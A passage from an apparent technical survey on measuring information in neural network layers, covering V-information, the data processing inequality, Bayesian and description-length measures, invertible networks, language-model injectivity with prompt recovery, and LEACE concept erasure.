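Monotonicity returns if the probe families meet van Rooyen's closure condition. Let $L_2 = f(L_1)$, and let $\mathcal{V}_1$ and $\mathcal{V}_2$ be the families for the two layers. The condition is that $\mathcal{V}_1$ contains $q \circ f$, the layer followed by the probe, for every $q$ in $\mathcal{V}_2$. Since $q \circ f$ has the same loss on $L_1$ as $q$ has on $L_2$, it follows that

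$$H_{\mathcal{V}_1}(A \mid L_1) \le H_{\mathcal{V}_2}(A \mid L_2)$$

If both families also have the same loss without a representation, V-information cannot rise from $L_1$ to $L_2$. Van Rooyen's proof compares only the sets of available rules, so the result holds for accuracy, error in degrees or any other measure of loss.

In the worked example, the step from the input to layer 1 breaks the condition for linear classifiers because it includes a ReLU. The step to layer 2 satisfies it because a linear function of one unit is also a linear function of both units. More generally, multiplying a layer by a matrix and adding constants cannot raise linear V-information, so any rise in the linear V-information of a full layer state must come from a nonlinear step such as a ReLU.

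Using the same kind of small neural network as a probe at every layer usually doesn't satisfy the condition either. A probe with one hidden layer generally can't compute the original network's next layer and then apply another probe with one hidden layer. The probe on the earlier layer has to be larger. If each layer's probe consisted of an exact copy of all the later layers, without retraining, followed by the final layer's probe, the score would be the same at every depth.

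Williamson and Cranko (2024), in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, replace the inequality with an equation. They write $E$ for an experiment in Blackwell's sense, $S$ for a processing step applied to its outcome, and $I_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the information that a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ can extract. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(ES) = I_{S\mathcal{F}}(E)$$

Here $ES$ is the experiment followed by the processing, and $S\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions that run the processing and then apply a member of $\mathcal{F}$. For probes, the lowest loss that a family achieves on a later layer equals the lowest loss achieved on the earlier layer by running the intervening layer and then applying a probe from that family. If the layer adds noise, the equation averages the losses, rather than the predictions, over the noise.

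In the worked example, linear classifiers extract 1 bit from layer 1, so linear classifiers placed after the two ReLU units extract 1 bit from the input. The rise from 0 to 1 bit is the difference between what linear classifiers can extract from the same pair of input bits with and without those units. Williamson and Cranko describe this as changing the "ruler" used to measure information. When $S\mathcal{F}$ lies inside $\mathcal{F}$, the family used at the earlier layer includes everything in the family for the later layer, and the ordinary inequality follows.

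Their theorem covers attributes with a finite number of values, such as yaw divided into eight ranges, but not continuous ones, such as the exact yaw angle. It also assumes that the true distribution is known. They leave the theorem's relationship to the traditional inequality for mutual information to a second paper.

### A peak in the middle of a speech model

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use the same reasoning to explain probe scores that peak at middle depth. They treat a probe's score as an estimate that falls below the true mutual information by an unknown amount, rather than as a separate quantity like V-information. In their account, mutual information declines with depth, but the attribute becomes easier for a linear probe to separate, which raises the estimate. The estimate peaks where the loss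 of information begins to outweigh the gain from easier separation.

This informal argument shows that a peak is compatible with the data processing inequality. It does not predict how quickly separability improves or information disappears, so it cannot establish whether or where a peak should occur.

They do prove that a linear probe can estimate the mutual information with an error below $e^{-d}$ nats if the two values of a yes-or-no attribute are equally common and some linear function of the representation separates them by a margin of at least $d$. They propose this margin as a measure of how good a representation is. But multiplying the function's weights by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so the margin in layer 1 of the worked example can be made arbitrarily large. The margin describes the representation itself only if something limits the size of the weights. With such a limit,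 a layer that merely multiplied every activation by ten could improve a probe's score without changing either the mutual information or the V-information for unrestricted linear classifiers.

For their experiments, Choi and colleagues used the smallest version of XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters that learned from unlabelled recordings in many languages. They took words and phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) from a dataset of 116.5 hours of speech in six languages. After they removed long clips and rare classes, 76 words and 99 phonemes remained. They averaged each layer's activations over the duration of a clip and trained three kinds of probe to identify the word or phoneme:

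- a linear classifier
- a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units
- the rest of XLS-R above the layer in question, which they fine-tuned (trained further) together with a final linear classifier

The fine-tuned probe nearly satisfies the closure condition, because the probe for an earlier layer includes all the layers that the probe for a later one uses.

For words, the linear estimate was highest in the middle of the network. The fine-tuned probe gave a higher estimate than the linear probe at every layer, and the small neural network fell between them at the five depths where Choi and colleagues tested it. This is good evidence that the linear curve understates how much word information the layers contain. It also weakens their explanation of the fall after the peak, which is that later layers retain word information in a nonlinear form that the linear probe misses, so at least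 part of the fall comes from a widening gap rather than lost information, as when layer 2 passes on $h_1$ in the worked example.

The fine-tuned estimate dropped steeply near the end of the network. At that depth, the probe has few layers left to rerun and is almost a linear classifier. The drop could come from the smaller probe, from lost information, or from both. Separating these causes would require measuring the true mutual information, which Choi and colleagues did not do.

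In the earlier layers, the fine-tuned probe had a better log-loss score than the linear probe but slightly lower accuracy. Choi and colleagues prove that accuracy places only loose limits on the score. When a probe gets a yes-or-no attribute wrong, it has given the true answer a probability below 1/2, so its log loss on that example is more than 1 bit. If the two values are equally common, a probe with 75% accuracy must therefore score below 0.75 bit. Its score can be far below zero if it gives its wrong answers high probability, as in the worked example, where the score is −0.44 bit.

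Averaging over time adds another complication, because a later layer's average can carry more information about an attribute than an earlier layer's average without violating the data processing inequality. If the fine-tuned layers received the whole sequence before averaging, as layers of this kind normally would, part of their advantage came from having access to more of the representation. The study also covers only one model, and the peak depended on the attribute. For example, the linear curve for phonemes had no peak in the middle.

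Choi and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the task. They tested this by raising the minimum number of examples a word needed to be included, which left fewer words to distinguish. As the minimum rose, the peak in the linear curve gradually disappeared, while the fine-tuned estimate, as a share of the attribute's entropy, stayed roughly constant. But they describe the linear curve as never rising for the easiest version of the word task and never falling for phonemes, so difficulty alone does not explain the shape for phonemes. Raising the minimum also removed the words with the least training data, and the amount of training data can change a curve even when V-information stays the same.

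### Probes trained on limited data

V-information belongs to the best probe in a family, but researchers have to find a probe using a finite set of examples. In the usual procedure, which *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out, they fit the probe on one dataset and score it on another. For a trained probe $\hat{q}$, the gap has two parts:

$$G(\hat{q}) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} G(q) + \left[G(\hat{q}) - \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} G(q)\right]$$

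The first part reflects the best that any probe in the family can do. The part in brackets is the extra loss from choosing a probe that isn't the best in the family, and it usually shrinks as the training set grows. Either part can be smaller at a deeper layer.

Suppose an early layer consists of 900 numbers, and yaw is a linear function of them plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The next layer passes on 100 of those numbers and drops 800 that play no part in predicting yaw. Mutual information and linear V-information are the same at both layers. If the activations follow a normal distribution and a researcher fits $p$ weights to $n$ examples by ordinary least squares, the expected squared error on new photographs is

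$$25\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

With 1,000 examples, the typical error, taken as the square root of this value, is about 15.9 degrees at the early layer and 5.3 at the next. With 100,000 examples, it is about 5.0 degrees at both. The error falls sharply with depth on the smaller training set only because the probe has fewer irrelevant numbers to fit at the later layer. Penalizing large weights during training would reduce the difference.

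Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error when researchers estimate V-information by finding the best probe for a sample and scoring it on that same sample. If every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the estimate from $n$ examples differs from the true V-information by at most

$$4\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise in a sample of $n$ examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the limit takes about four times as many examples. A richer family can have a smaller best-case gap but a larger complexity term.

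The guarantee can be too loose to settle whether a small rise is real. Xu and colleagues give an explicit error bound for linear prediction with weights of limited size and a fixed variance of 1. If the representation and the attribute both have length at most 1, the bound is about 0.35 nat at 95% confidence with 10,000 examples, while V-information itself cannot exceed 0.5 nat. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 0.035 nat. Actual errors may be much smaller, since the bound has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

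A probe's score tends to overestimate V-information when measured on the probe's training examples, because the probe has partly fitted patterns specific to them. On new examples, the score tends to underestimate V-information, because the probe is rarely the best one in its family.

The closure condition therefore guarantees only that a matching probe exists on the earlier layer. A researcher can build that probe by copying the intervening layers into it. A probe that has to learn those layers from a few thousand labelled examples may fail to learn them, in which case the later layer will still score higher.

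## Competing accounts of what counts as information in a representation

Researchers agree on how to split a probe's score into mutual information and a probe gap. They disagree about which quantity to call "information", and so about what it means for a layer to encode an attribute. The earlier 20-bit example helps compare their views. In that example, the attribute is whether an early layer has an odd number of ones, and the next layer contains only the answer.

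Alain and Bengio first use Shannon's definition, under which the information a network gains at each layer is "technically, none". Because entropy doesn't explain what happens when engineers add more layers, they propose a second definition, in which information is how suitable a representation is for immediate use by a linear classifier. By this definition, a photograph of a lion has more information than a page of hexadecimal digits encoding the same image, because its form is easier to classify.

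The best argument offered for probing with linear classifiers is that an image classifier itself ends in a linear classifier. The earlier layers must put the data into a form that this final classifier can use, so a linear probe at a given layer shows how much of that work the network has done by that point.

This argument works for the label that engineers trained the network to predict. But a face recognition network has no final linear classifier for yaw, so nothing about the network makes linear probes the natural choice for that attribute. The lion example doesn't justify choosing linear classifiers either. A person recognizes the lion using a visual system that is far from linear, and a linear classifier would probably do badly on both the raw pixels and the digits.

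### Mutual information and the best probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that mutual information is the natural way to define how much a representation encodes. An estimate of mutual information based on a probe's expected log loss never exceeds the true value, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

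Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether a successful probe reveals linguistic structure in a representation or has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference in terms of information, which contradicts the common preference for simple probes.

They also accept an awkward consequence. They assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. The sentence $S$ is then recoverable from its vectors, and applying the data processing inequality in both directions gives

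$$I(A;S) \ge I(A;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(A;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(A;S)$$

All the terms must be equal, so BERT's output has exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Under the same assumption, even one word's vector, though only part of the network's state, determines the whole sentence, so a perfect probe could read any property of the sentence from it.

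To put BERT's scores in context, Pimentel and colleagues compare each vector with a fixed vector for the same word, which ignores the rest of the sentence. They call the difference in mutual information the gain. With perfect probes, the gain would be how much a sentence reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. They acknowledge that this amount depends on the language rather than on BERT.

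Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural network probes for each representation in each of eleven languages and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. BERT's true gain in information about part of speech over a fixed word vector cannot be negative, because the fixed vector is a function of BERT's vector. Yet the measured gain was negative in six languages when they used fixed vectors from fastText. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, while the probe on fastText left 0.23. They attribute the negative gains to a larger probe gap for BERT, meaning that its probe left more uncertainty above the true minimum. Choosing the best available probe therefore did not remove the influence of the gap, and they end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously.

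Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They argue that a low expected loss can come either from high mutual information or from a small probe gap, which they interpret as the probe learning the task. This is too loose for a single layer, because a very low loss requires both. The distinction does matter when comparing two representations, because a difference in their losses can come from either source.

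### Information that computation can create

V-information is one way to define how easily information can be extracted from a representation. Xu and colleagues treat it as a generalization of Shannon information and say that computation can increase V-information.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that computation creates information. They point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without studying any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, even though its weights take up megabytes and it plays with sophisticated strategy. They attribute this mismatch to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

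They instead ask how briefly an observer with limited running time $T$ can describe some data $X$. The observer chooses a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the data, pays for the program's length $|P|$ in bits, and then pays for whatever the program fails to predict:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that run within the time limit. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that this observer can learn. The other term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer still cannot predict. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program that gives every series the same probability does as well as any other. A string that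 alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

Computation can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a long string of $n$ bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is at most $k$, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly $n$ for polynomial-time observers, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe. The added entropy is apparent randomness, which is of no use for reading an attribute.

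Their evidence about structure comes from an experiment on rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. They updated every row 48 times using a fixed rule based on neighbouring cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and under another they made no progress. Under a third, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and took the same number of steps to run, so the amount of computation did not determine how much learnable structure it produced.

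Finzi and colleagues say that their measure, epiplexity, is not Shannon information, so their results don't conflict with the data processing inequality. Its conditional version is the length of the best program for predicting one variable from another, not a measure of how easy an attribute is to read. In the 20-bit example, given enough data to justify the program's length, the best program for the early layer has to work out whether the number of ones is odd, while the best program for the next layer only has to copy a bit. Conditional epiplexity therefore falls between the layers, while linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

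### Information for an agent with limited data

Mutual information and V-information are both calculated from the true distribution, which a real probe has to learn from examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, by Pimentel and Cotterell, includes the learner's knowledge in its definition of information. Pimentel and Cotterell had both worked on the 2020 argument for mutual information, and they now regard its conclusion as a sign that mutual information is the wrong tool when data are limited.

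They imagine an agent with a set of possible models, a prior belief about which model is right, and a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples. The agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule and then makes predictions. Its expected loss without the representation is

$$H_\theta(A \mid d_N) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p_\theta(a \mid d_N)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $p_\theta$ is the agent's belief. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in this loss when the agent can also see the representation:

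$$I_\theta(L \to A \mid d_N) = H_\theta(A \mid d_N) - H_\theta(A \mid L, d_N)$$

The agent predicts using its beliefs after $N$ examples, even if another model in its set would predict better, so Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose that $A$ and $L$ are independent fair bits, but an agent with no data believes that they match with probability 2/3. Its expected loss is 1 bit if it ignores $L$ and about 1.085 bits if it uses $L$, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bit.

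Pimentel and Cotterell prove by counterexample that the data processing inequality does not hold for this quantity. In their example, $Y$ is a count from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent events in a period, with mean $\mu$. A processing step subtracts the mean to give $Z = Y - \mu$, and the attribute is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-Z})$. The agent knows all of this except the value of $\mu$.

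Suppose that the true mean is 4, the count $Y$ is 7, and the agent considers means of 4 and 10 equally likely. The attribute has about a 95% chance of being 1 if the mean is 4, but only about a 5% chance if it is 10, so the agent predicts 50%. If the agent instead receives $Z = Y - 4 = 3$, it doesn't need to know the mean and predicts 95%. Subtracting a constant is reversible, so $Y$ and $Z$ have the same mutual information with the attribute, but $Z$ has higher Bayesian mutual information.

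The advantage of $Z$ shrinks as the agent sees more data and learns the mean. More generally, as the data grows, and under certain technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to mutual information if the agent's models include the true one, and to V-information for that set of models if they don't.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained neural probes on datasets of increasing size. With few training examples, BERT and two related models gave negative Bayesian mutual information about grammatical relations between English words, while fastText vectors gave positive values. The probes only approximated a Bayesian agent, because each used a single set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. The measured quantity was therefore close to an ordinary probe score, reported as a function of the size of the probe's training set.

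### The cost of extraction

Some researchers measure how much it costs a probe to learn an attribute. Pimentel and Cotterell describe two measures of this kind. Voita and Titov's description length, from 2020, has an interpretation in terms of sending labels to someone who already has the representations. The sender and receiver train identical probes as they go. The sender encodes each label using the probe's current probabilities, and both sides then train their probes on it. The total cost is

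$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 q_{n-1}(a_n \mid l_n)$$

where $q_{n-1}$ is the probe after $n-1$ examples. This is the area under the probe's learning curve. A representation that lets the probe learn quickly gives a shorter description.

Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length, also from 2020, subtracts the entropy that would remain even if the true distribution were known, leaving only the description length due to learning. Sample complexity, the number of examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss, comes from the same curve. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues offer a quick estimate of epiplexity by measuring the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss.

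These measures can differ between layers even when the probe family is powerful enough to read the attribute perfectly from each one. In the 20-bit example, a lookup-table probe predicts 50% for a pattern it hasn't seen and repeats the recorded answer for one it has.

| Measure | Early layer (20 bits) | Next layer (1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| V-information for linear classifiers | 0 bits | 1 bit |
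| V-information for lookup tables | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Bayesian mutual information after 1,000 examples, lookup table | about 0.001 bit | about 1 bit |
| Description length of 1,000 labels, lookup table | about 1,000 bits | about 2 bits |
| Examples needed for an expected loss of 0.1 bit, lookup table | about 2.4 million | 4 |

The description length still depends on the learner. Suppose a learner assumes the attribute is whether some unknown subset of the 20 bits contains an odd number of ones. A Bayesian learner that assigns equal prior probability to all $2^{20}$ subsets can encode any number of labels at the early layer in at most 20 bits total. The lookup table would eventually need 1,048,576 bits. Description length therefore avoids a strict limit on the probe family, but it still requires a choice of learner, which can change the result by a factor of more than 50,000.

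Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length goes to infinity as the dataset grows, and that surplus description length does too when the probe has continuous weights. They prefer Bayesian mutual information because it converges. This is a weak reason when comparing layers, since a researcher can use the same number of examples at each one. Convergence is also a drawback if the agent's models include the true one, because the limit is then mutual information, which no longer shows how easy the attribute is to read.

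### Whether information enters through the choice of function

Nottingham, who notes that she is not trained in the field, argues in a blog post that these comparisons leave out a source of information. A processing step helps only if someone has chosen the right function, which takes knowledge. In the Poisson example, whoever subtracts the mean has to know it. She adds that engineers train functions such as BERT on a great deal of data, and that comparing only BERT's input with its output ignores that data.

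Her objection is correct for the Poisson example. The data processing inequality applies to a fixed function, and someone who already knows the true distribution learns nothing about the attribute from being told the function. The agent is unsure of the distribution, so the function does give it information. If it is told that the processing step subtracts 4, it knows that the mean is 4. It can then do the subtraction itself, so $Z$ no longer has any advantage over $Y$.

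The same reasoning applies to a layer whose weights $W$ come from training. Let $I$ now stand for mutual information calculated from the beliefs of an agent that is unsure of the distribution. Anyone who has $L_1$ and the weights can compute $L_2$, so

$$I(A;L_2,W) \le I(A;L_1,W) = I(A;L_1) + I(A;W \mid L_1)$$

The last term is the information the weights add about the attribute for an agent that already has $L_1$. The inequality can appear to fail if this term counts toward the later layer but not the earlier one. It holds again if the agent has the weights in both cases.

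Nottingham's objection to the encryption example is less successful. She argues that an interceptor who tries every possible decryption needs to know the language to recognize the right one. This is true of many ciphers with secret keys, but not of RSA, where the public key is enough to check each candidate message. The public key also determines the private key, so the private key gives no new information to an agent with unlimited computing power. For everyone else, it saves an enormous amount of computation. Processing can therefore help even when the choice of function adds no information in Shannon's sense.

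She also claims that "Every processing function must be learned". The two ReLU units in the earlier worked example are a counterexample, because a person can write them down without any data. In Alain and Bengio's tests on handwritten digits, even layers with random weights improved the scores of linear probes.

Her point about trained networks still matters, and program length can measure what the comparison leaves out. If a program predicts the attribute from a later layer, an observer of the earlier layer can run the intervening layer $f$ and then the same program. This takes more time and adds about $|f|$ bits to the program, so for an observer with that extra time, the total description at the earlier layer is longer by at most about $|f|$ bits. That difference is small for two ReLU units, but it could be millions of bits for a layer with millions of trained weights. A researcher with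 a few thousand labelled photographs may be unable to learn such a layer from scratch, but can use one that is already trained by probing someone else's network.

### Whether a rise violates the inequality

Papers that use the same definition of V-information sometimes differ on whether it violates the data processing inequality. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that decrypting a text increases its usable information and say that this "violates the data processing inequality". Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say that a feature computed from an input can have more V-information than the input itself, but that this "does not violate" the inequality because the feature only makes existing information more usable. Ethayarajh is an author of both papers.

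The two statements use "data processing inequality" differently. The term can refer to a theorem about mutual information, which a rise in V-information does not contradict. It can also refer to the property that processing never increases a given measure of information. V-information lacks this property, so decryption violates the inequality in this second sense. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* is clearer because it says that the inequality does not hold for Bayesian information.

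The disagreement over whether computation "creates" information is also partly about what "information" means. Zhang and colleagues are referring to Shannon information when they say that a feature creates no new information, while Finzi and colleagues are referring to information for an observer with limited computing power when they say that computation can create it. Both groups could therefore accept every number in the table above.

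### What a claim of encoding should mean

Even if researchers agreed on vocabulary, they would still have to decide what "this layer encodes yaw" should mean. That definition determines which evidence supports the claim.

Mutual information is the right standard for a claim that nobody can recover an attribute. A company that stores face representations might promise that they don't reveal a person's sex. Low V-information for linear classifiers wouldn't justify that promise, because an attacker could refute it with a single successful probe of another kind.

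Mutual information is a poor standard for claims that encoding rises with depth, because the data processing inequality already rules out any increase. Such a claim is informative only if it is about predictability, and it must then specify who or what is predicting the attribute from the layer.

The right probe and measure depend on the purpose of the claim. To find out what the rest of a network could easily use, a researcher should choose probes that resemble the next few layers. Pimentel and colleagues accept a version of this argument when they say that simple probes may show whether information is structured so that later users can exploit it. An engineer with 1,000 labelled photographs needs to know how well a probe performs after training on 1,000 examples, so Bayesian mutual information or description length at that sample size is more relevant than the best score any probe in the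 family could achieve.

Which of two layers encodes an attribute more strongly can depend on the family of probes used, even when V-information is measured exactly and on the full state of each layer. Suppose that the next layer in the 20-bit example gives the wrong answer in a random 11% of cases. V-information then rises from 0 to about 0.5 bit for linear classifiers, but falls from 1 bit to about 0.5 for a family of probes that can also tell whether the number of ones is odd.

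## Experiments where the information is fixed and only its form changes

In the worked examples, we could calculate mutual information exactly because the inputs were only a few bits long. Nobody can do that for photographs or long texts, but researchers don't need the calculation if they can show that every layer's state determines the input. Each layer then has as much mutual information with any attribute as the input has, so any change in the score of a probe on the full state must come from the probe gap.

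### An image network that runs backwards

Image networks usually contain steps that discard detail. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small region of a channel. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier without such steps. Its state at depth $j$ has two halves, $x_j$ and $\tilde{x}_j$, and each block computes

$$x_{j+1} = S(\tilde{x}_j), \qquad \tilde{x}_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde{x}_j)$$

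Here $F$ is a small stack of learned layers with ReLUs, and $S$ either changes nothing or rearranges the numbers. To run the block backwards, we undo the rearrangement to get $\tilde{x}_j$, compute $F(\tilde{x}_j)$ again, and subtract it from $\tilde{x}_{j+1}$ to get $x_j$. We never have to invert $F$, so the block is reversible even if $F$ loses information. Suppose $x_j$ is 3, $\tilde{x}_j$ is −5, $S$ changes nothing, and $F$ is a single ReLU. The ReLU turns −5 into 0, but the block also passes the −5 on unchanged, so the next state is −5 and 3.

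The operation $S$ shrinks the picture without pooling by moving neighbouring positions into separate channels. In the fully invertible version, every state up to the final layer has 150,528 numbers, as many as the input photograph. This version misclassified 26.7% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary residual network with slightly fewer weights. Jacobsen and colleagues ran the network backwards and recovered the photographs with an average relative error of about three parts in a million.

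At each depth, they trained a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe on 120,000 photographs from 100 of the categories. The nearest-neighbour probe gives each photograph the category of the most similar stored representation. Both probes became steadily more accurate with depth, with the largest jump in the last three layers. The linear probe ended slightly above the network's own 77% accuracy on these categories. Probe accuracy also rose progressively in the ordinary residual network, which isn't guaranteed to be invertible. We therefore can't tell from a rising curve whether a network has kept or discarded information about its input.

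The test is imperfect because the probes didn't read the whole state. Jacobsen and colleagues first averaged each channel over all positions in the picture. Near the input, these averages keep little more than the picture's overall colour, so their mutual information with the category may well have risen with depth.

We can still treat the result as a change of form in the full state, because a linear classifier of the averages is also a linear classifier of the full state that uses the same weights at every position. But each half of the state has 24 channels after an early reduction in resolution and 1,536 at the end, so the later linear probes have 64 times as many weights. Moving positions into channels would add these weights even if the network had learned nothing. A stricter test would train probes on all 150,528 numbers in the state at every depth, although 120,000 photographs would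 be few for probes of that size.

Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some small changes to a photograph affect the final state much more than others. For a typical photograph, the 1,000 most sensitive directions account for 80% of the network's local response (measured by squared size), and the top 10,000 account for 97%. The remaining directions still carry information, but on such a small scale that a probe may be unable to use it.

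### Language models that keep the whole prompt

i-RevNet needed a special design, but many language models may preserve their inputs without one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text. In these models, each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt. They proved that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position of the final layer. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective.

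Their proof starts with two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and measures the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The model's components are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, much as a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. Since the vocabulary and maximum length are finite, the same holds for all pairs of prompts at once. Finally, they show that gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with positive volume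 to a set with zero volume, so training preserves the result.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, such as GELU, so it does not cover ReLU. It applies to gradient descent on full or partial batches, whereas developers usually train large models with adaptive methods such as Adam. Someone could also deliberately break the property by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

The result extends to earlier layers because the first few blocks of a transformer are themselves a smaller transformer. It therefore covers the last position after every block, but not before the first one, when the vector records only the final token and its place in the prompt. "The cat sat" and "A dog sat" start with identical vectors at the last position. Mutual information between that position and the subject of the sentence can really rise across the first block, as it did at one position in the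 noun-and-verb example. After that it is constant. If $S$ is the prompt and $L_\ell$ is the last position's vector after block $\ell$, then for any attribute $A$

$$I(A;L_\ell) = I(A;S) \qquad \text{for every } \ell \ge 1$$

If the attribute is a function of the prompt, such as whether it mentions a city, this mutual information equals the attribute's entropy. Wherever the theorem applies, any further rise in a probe's score at the last position comes from a change in the information's form. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume a similar property for BERT, and it remains an assumption because BERT is not a decoder-only model.

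#### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations, using an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the vectors at all positions of one layer and the model's weights up to that layer. To find the first token, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the first vector. It then keeps that token and finds the next one the same way. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes at most $T \times V$ tests. SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

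The theorem guarantees that the last position's vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. SIPIT is also far more powerful than an ordinary probe, since it contains a copy of the model's layers and runs them for every guess. It can therefore succeed on activations where a linear probe fails.

#### What rounding does

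The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round. A rounded vector has only finitely many possible values, so the theorem's argument, which relies on sets with zero volume, can't rule out two prompts sharing the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no matches at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, both well above their threshold of 0.000001. Distances, like margins, also grow when a layer merely scales up its activations, so the increase doesn't show that later layers hold more information.

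They also placed 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" in every case, yet no two vectors at the last position matched. The vectors still contained information about the earlier text that made no difference to the predicted word.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no matches either, and SIPIT still recovered every test prompt from two models with such weights. Rounding the activations is a more direct threat because it makes the vectors for different prompts harder to tell apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no matches in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

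Even when no two vectors match exactly, the differences between them can be too small to use. Suppose a layer stores two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, in a single activation equal to $a + 0.000001b$. The activation determines both bits, but a probe that reads it only to the nearest thousandth gets no information about $b$. If the next layer stores $b$ in its own activation, the probe's score for $b$ rises from 0 to 1 bit. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that vectors differ but not by how much. An ordinary language model could therefore preserve the whole prompt in exact arithmetic even though part of it is unreadable at limited precision.

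The guarantee also requires the inputs to be token sequences. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, because several of their components can map different vectors to the same one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave image transformers as an open problem, so their result doesn't apply to yaw in a face recognition network.

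### Erasing an attribute from linear probes

Concept erasure edits a representation so that linear V-information about an attribute is zero, without fixing how much mutual information remains. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which does this with the smallest possible change to the representation, measured by average squared distance.

The method relies on the fact that linear probes can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. Linear probes fail when the averages are equal for the same reason they fail on the toy network's two-bit input, and the argument holds for any convex loss, such as log loss.

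LEACE makes the averages equal using the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. $P$ then picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the data removes the correlation. For a yes-or-no attribute, the subtraction removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

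How much mutual information the edit removes along with that direction depends on the data. If the representations for the two attribute values follow normal distributions that differ only in their averages, the edit makes the distributions identical and removes all of it. The two-bit input is the opposite extreme. Its average is (0.5, 0.5) whether or not the bits differ, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe could still read the full bit of mutual information. The toy network's next layer then makes the averages unequal, because $h_2$ averages 0.5 when the bits match and 0 when they differ. A linear probe can then extract some information about whether the bits match.

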